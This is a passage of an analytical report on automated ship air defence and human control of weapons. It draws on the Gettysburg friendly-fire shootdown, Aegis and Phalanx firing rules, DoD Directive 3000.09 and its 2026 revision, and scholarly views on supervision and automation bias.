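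More time might have helped, but the investigators' finding suggests that lack of time was not the main problem. The strike group had enough time, and nobody used it to get the right information to Hodges. He could also have waited a little even if the target had been a real cruise missile. In the earlier comparison of automatic and ordered shots, a crew that took 15 seconds to order a shot at a subsonic missile still intercepted it nearly 14 km away. Fifteen seconds is long enough to check over the radio whether anyone has a jet on that bearing, if someone thinks to ask and someone else answers.

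Radar could probably have shown faster than radio whether the contacts were jets or missiles. A Super Hornet slows to about 140 knots (72 m/s) just before it lands, while a C-802 flies at about 300 m/s. Over five seconds the jet covers 360 m and the missile 1.5 km. The jets' speed and height that night are not public. They may have been flying much faster earlier in their approach, and the second jet sped up once it was under attack. But according to The Washington Times, the report refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. Speed and height may have been among them.

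A stricter rule would have helped only if it used information that was still correct. The table shows how four rules would treat a jet coming in to land with a broken IFF. The first two are the invented examples from the discussion of Aegis doctrine.

| Rule | Would it have allowed a shot at the jet? |
|---|---|
| Engage tracks that are below 100 m, faster than 200 m/s and give no friendly reply | No, provided the radar measured its speed and height correctly |
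| The same rule, widened for drones to 50 m/s and 4,000 m | Yes, if it was heading for the ship |
| Engage any track with a hostile label | Yes, once an operator had labeled it a missile |
| Never engage a track on the carrier's landing path without a radio check | Not until someone had checked |

The group had been fighting drones as well as missiles that night, so its crews had good reason to want the wider rule despite the risk to jets. The last rule is the safest for the jets, but it would delay the response to a real missile arriving along the same path. The crew would also have to know where that path was, and Gettysburg's watch team apparently did not.

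The simplest precaution would have been to test the IFF regularly against a jet in a known position. If the display had shown no reply from a jet waiting to land in plain view, the watch would have known not to treat a missing reply as evidence that a contact was hostile.

An automatic setting would have carried out whichever rule the crew had chosen. Under the first rule in the table, Aegis would probably not have fired at any of the three jets, a better result than the captain's. Under the second or third, it might have fired at all three and launched sooner. Its inputs were also faulty, so taking the captain out of the decision would not by itself have protected anyone. A crew member's restraint, doubt or perhaps just slowness seems to have saved the third jet.

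### The German frigate's missed shots

In February 2024, the crew of the German frigate Hessen also mistakenly fired missiles at a friendly aircraft, a US MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles missed because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. The malfunction saved the drone, but it might also have made the frigate miss a real attacker. On Gettysburg, by contrast, faulty equipment helped cause the crew to mistake a friendly jet for a target. The MQ-9 also had nobody aboard who could see the missiles coming and radio the ship to stop.

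## Whether a few seconds of supervision amounts to human control

A captain apparently ordered both of Gettysburg's missile launches, and both missiles pursued friendly jets. US policy also lets a ship's weapons select targets and fire without an order for each shot against some attacks, provided that a person supervises. In the earlier cruise missile example, that person would have about six seconds to object. Whether this is human control depends partly on the wording of the policy, but more on what a watchstander can find out in that time.

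### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for the judgment.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a general class of targets. Under these definitions, a crew that tells Aegis to engage anything low, fast and inbound has not selected a target, because it has described only a class.

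Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator". The change means little by itself, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Some ship defenses are exempt from this approval. The exemption covers "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets" if their purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". One of the permitted uses is "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel", which appears to cover destroyers.

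The exemption removes only the senior review. A ship's weapon still has to allow appropriate human judgment, pass realistic tests and undergo a legal review. Its controls have to make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. The services have to certify that operators are trained, and anyone who authorizes the weapon's use has to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. That last duty applies to the captain who approves a rule hours before an attack as well as to the watchstander who could veto the shot.

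### Auto-Special and Phalanx under the exemption

| Condition | Aegis in Auto-Special | Phalanx in automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages without further input | Yes, once a track meets an active rule | Yes |
| An operator can stop it | Before launch | Yes, though a burst may be nearly over |
| Engages materiel targets | Missiles and drones, if the rule is narrow enough | Missiles, though its tests may also admit an aircraft |
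| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes for a sea-skimming missile; doubtful for one slow drone | Yes for a missile this close |
| Defends a platform with people aboard | Yes | Yes |

Both systems seem to qualify when they defend the ship against cruise missiles. The Pentagon hasn't published its own classification of either. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

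The directive has a separate exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, but only for those with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Aegis has such a mode, Auto-Special, so it doesn't qualify for this exemption even though crews normally order each shot.

A Samad drone flying at 70 m/s takes about seven minutes to cover 30 km, which is hard to call time-critical unless the crew detects it late or many drones arrive together. A broad drone rule in Auto-Special might therefore go beyond the exemption, and the directive forbids commanders to exceed it without specific approval. But the directive doesn't define "time-critical", so a commander could argue that a drone becomes time-critical once it is close.

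Human control is harder to establish for Phalanx. An operator-supervised weapon must let someone end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a watchstander can't react in time to prevent the gun's first 150 rounds. The real chance to intervene comes earlier, after the gun ranks a target as a threat and before it opens fire. By NavWeaps' figures, that interval lasts 18 seconds for a subsonic missile and 31 seconds for a jet flying at 175 m/s. This amounts to supervision only if someone is watching the console during that time.

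### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was about 3 September. As of early October 2026, no updated directive appears to be public, though one may exist.

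The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A crew with a person on the loop could meet that definition without approving individual shots. The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

CSIS wants the update to cover targeting software as well as the drone or munition that delivers the force. Its examples come mainly from Ukraine, but the point applies easily to a destroyer. In Auto-Special, the ship's computers, not the missile, determine which track meets the rule, so a review of the missile alone would miss the autonomous part of the system.

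NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon manual on how US forces choose targets. The new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the official's second statement can be true only if the department doesn't count the gun's computer as AI.

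Allied wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's. British and American destroyers can defend against the same raid under differently worded standards, and a captain could not tell from either wording whether six seconds is enough.

### Montgomery: trust before the attack

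In 2019, Cmdr. Christi Montgomery argued that missiles would arrive too fast for a crew to approve every interceptor. Crews who distrusted Aegis would insist on approving each one anyway, and the delay could doom a ship. Since nobody can build that trust during an attack, she concluded that the Navy has to build it beforehand.

Her premise about speed doesn't fit most of what the Houthis fired, because a crew has time to wait 15 seconds for an order when a subsonic missile is detected on time. It fits better in a war with a better-armed enemy, or when the radar detects a missile late. The missile that came within a mile of Gravely may have been detected late, but Auto-Special would have helped only if Aegis had a good enough track of it.

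A different problem with Montgomery's premise about distrust is that some distrust is deserved. Gettysburg's watch team trusted a faulty IFF display, and more confidence in the equipment would have made the mistake more likely. Montgomery could answer that better preparation would have taught the crew about the fault, and the directive supports her by requiring training on a system's limitations as well as its capabilities. But the crew would then need to know when to doubt Aegis, which is harder to train than general confidence.

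### Scharre: judgment in the rule

The think tank CNAS published *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary on the revised directive. Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original in 2012, holds that people can exercise judgment when they write a weapon's rules and switch them on. The captain has already decided what kind of object the ship will shoot at, where and in what circumstances, and Aegis carries out that decision when a track meets those criteria.

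The directive is compatible with this view. It requires human judgment even for weapons that select their own targets, so people must be able to exercise that judgment without picking each target. This is only modest support, since Scharre helped write the policy.

Scharre's position requires the crew to understand what they have switched on. Montgomery's interviewees said they didn't fully understand how their doctrine statements interacted. Scharre's book *Army of None* describes a worse case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crew of a Patriot, an Army air-defense missile system, saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. Someone had put the system in an automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, though apparently nobody had decided to fire at that moment. It killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying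 home in an F/A-18.

The situation also has to stay close to what the crew foresaw. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders gave some of the strike jets a new task after takeoff. A rule based on the original flight plan would have been more than six hours old when the cruiser fired, and would have included the wrong return time for the jets.

Crews can limit this problem by keeping automatic rules active only for short periods. A captain who activates a rule for ten minutes, after checking that no jets are due, has exercised more judgment over any resulting shot than one who leaves it on overnight. The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. Short activations are an obvious way to meet that requirement, but the crew must then renew the rule while busy with other things.

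Scharre's position is also easier to defend because a supervisor can still stop the shot. The main disagreement with the next view is over how much protection that adds.

### Bode and Watts: a nominal role

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), studied automated features in air-defense systems and accidents involving those systems, including Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They argue that the operator's role is often nominal, because a person with a working control may still lack the time or understanding to refuse what the system proposes. In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the machine's choice.

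Their claim about time fits the shortest figure from the Red Sea, five to eight seconds, which comes from a rather weak study by the French Naval Academy. On Gettysburg, though, the main problem was missing information rather than lack of time. The captain had the authority to refuse, but what he needed to know had not reached him. This strongly supports the part of the argument about understanding. A person apparently ordered each shot on that ship, and adding an approval step would not have helped.

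One reply is that Bode and Watts studied accidents, which make supervisors look worse than they are because a sailor who correctly stops a shot usually leaves no wreck or public inquiry. Gettysburg's crew, for example, targeted the third jet but then held fire, for reasons that are not public. This reply weakens any claim about how often supervision fails, but it doesn't show that a supervisor with no information to act on has control.

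A supervisor is useful only if they are more likely to veto a shot at a friendly jet than a shot at a missile. In a hypothetical case, Aegis in Auto-Special is about to fire at 100 tracks, of which 98 are missiles and two are friendly jets.

| What the watchstander does | Jets spared, out of 2 | Missiles left for the inner layers, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Never vetoes | 0 | 0 |
| Has useful information; vetoes 90% of jets and 5% of missiles | 1.8 | 4.9 |
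| Guesses; vetoes 20% of everything | 0.4 | 19.6 |

The informed watchstander spares nearly all the jets, but also blocks five necessary shots. The watchstander who guesses does much worse with the same button and the same few seconds. More time would help the guesser only if it brought new information, such as a radio reply from the jet's carrier.

By this standard, six seconds can be enough for a person who already knows where the friendly aircraft are, but it is very little for someone who has not begun to identify the track. In the second case, people exercise most of their control when they write the rule and decide to activate it, as Scharre argues. If they did those things carelessly too, Bode and Watts are right to call the control nominal.

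### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's output when other evidence should make them question it. They may miss something because the computer didn't flag it, or do something wrong because the computer recommended it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

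The result raises doubts about the semi-auto setting, which relies on a person to reject bad suggestions, although the students were not a trained watch team and were not under fire. A watchstander with six seconds and a faulty IFF display would have a harder time catching an error than the students, who could look at an accurate gauge.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and disregard correct data from a machine. The Navy's inquiry into the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data recorded by Vincennes's Aegis system. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian IFF code. Yet in the last minutes before the captain fired, crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. Fogarty suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the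 data had played a major part. The sailors had expected an attack and seem to have interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A display that plainly showed whether it was climbing or descending might have corrected their false impression. The current directive addresses this kind of problem by requiring readily understandable controls, though a frightened person may still not believe even a clear display.

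Remedies for one fault can make the other worse. Crews taught to question every recommendation may reject a correct warning about a missile, while crews taught to accept recommendations quickly may fire at a jet. It would probably be better for instructors to run drills in which Aegis is usually right but has known faults that another source would reveal, so that watchstanders learn which sources to check in which situations. Crews would have to repeat the drills after each major software change, because an upgrade can remove one weakness and introduce another.

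### Missiles, jets and a bounded area

Ships are one of the easier places to justify automatic fire because the targets are mostly objects. A cruise missile has nobody aboard, can't surrender and has no civilian use. A weapon searching a town for fighters would have to tell people apart by what they are doing, which no simple test of speed and height can do.

A ship's crew can also limit the area in which a weapon fires automatically. The hypothetical sea-skimmer rule, with its 120-degree sector and 30 km range, covers about 940 square kilometers of sea. Phalanx's engagement zone, with a radius of 3.6 km, covers at most 41. Because the crew are there, they know whether the carrier has jets out and can switch the weapon off when the jets return. Someone who has sent an armed drone far inland, beyond radio contact, cannot check what is near it or switch it off.

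These advantages are weaker than they appear. Being aboard gives the crew knowledge but also puts them in danger, and people who think they are seconds from being hit have a strong reason to fire at an uncertain track. Since 2023, the directive has also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, whose supervisors may be far away. Limiting where the weapon may engage does not prevent stray rounds from hitting a ship beyond the target.

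Crewed aircraft are the main exception to the idea that these weapons target only objects. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed ships to use supervised automatic weapons "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", while the 2023 version refers to "materiel targets". Neither exemption mentions aircraft with people inside, which leaves two possible readings. On an ordinary reading, an attacking bomber is materiel even though destroying it would probably kill the crew, but on a stricter one, a weapon that engages a bomber known to have a crew is also selecting the people in it.

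Destroying a friendly jet or an airliner by mistake is an unintended engagement under the directive, whatever "materiel" means. The exemption is based on the assumption that the weapon is firing at an attacker, which is false when a friendly jet or airliner is mistaken for one.

Crewed aircraft usually give a ship more time than sea-skimming missiles. By the earlier formula, a radar 15 m above the water can detect a jet at 3,000 m from about 240 km away. At 175 m/s, the jet takes 20 minutes to come within 30 km. In that time, a watch team can identify it, tell everyone else and exclude it from the automatic rule. The few seconds available against a sea-skimmer don't excuse failing to identify an aircraft that has been visible on radar for 20 minutes. The ship has less time if the jet flies low, or if the radar loses it while a helicopter is landing, as may have happened on Gettysburg.

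Drones are the targets that a firing rule is most likely to confuse with airplanes, because they can fly like small crewed aircraft. Automatic fire is also least necessary against drones, because the ship's crew has minutes to respond. A captain could reserve Auto-Special for tracks that are both low and faster than 200 m/s, and require an order to fire on anything slower. The drawback is that in a large raid, when dozens of drones arrive together, the people giving those orders would run out of time.
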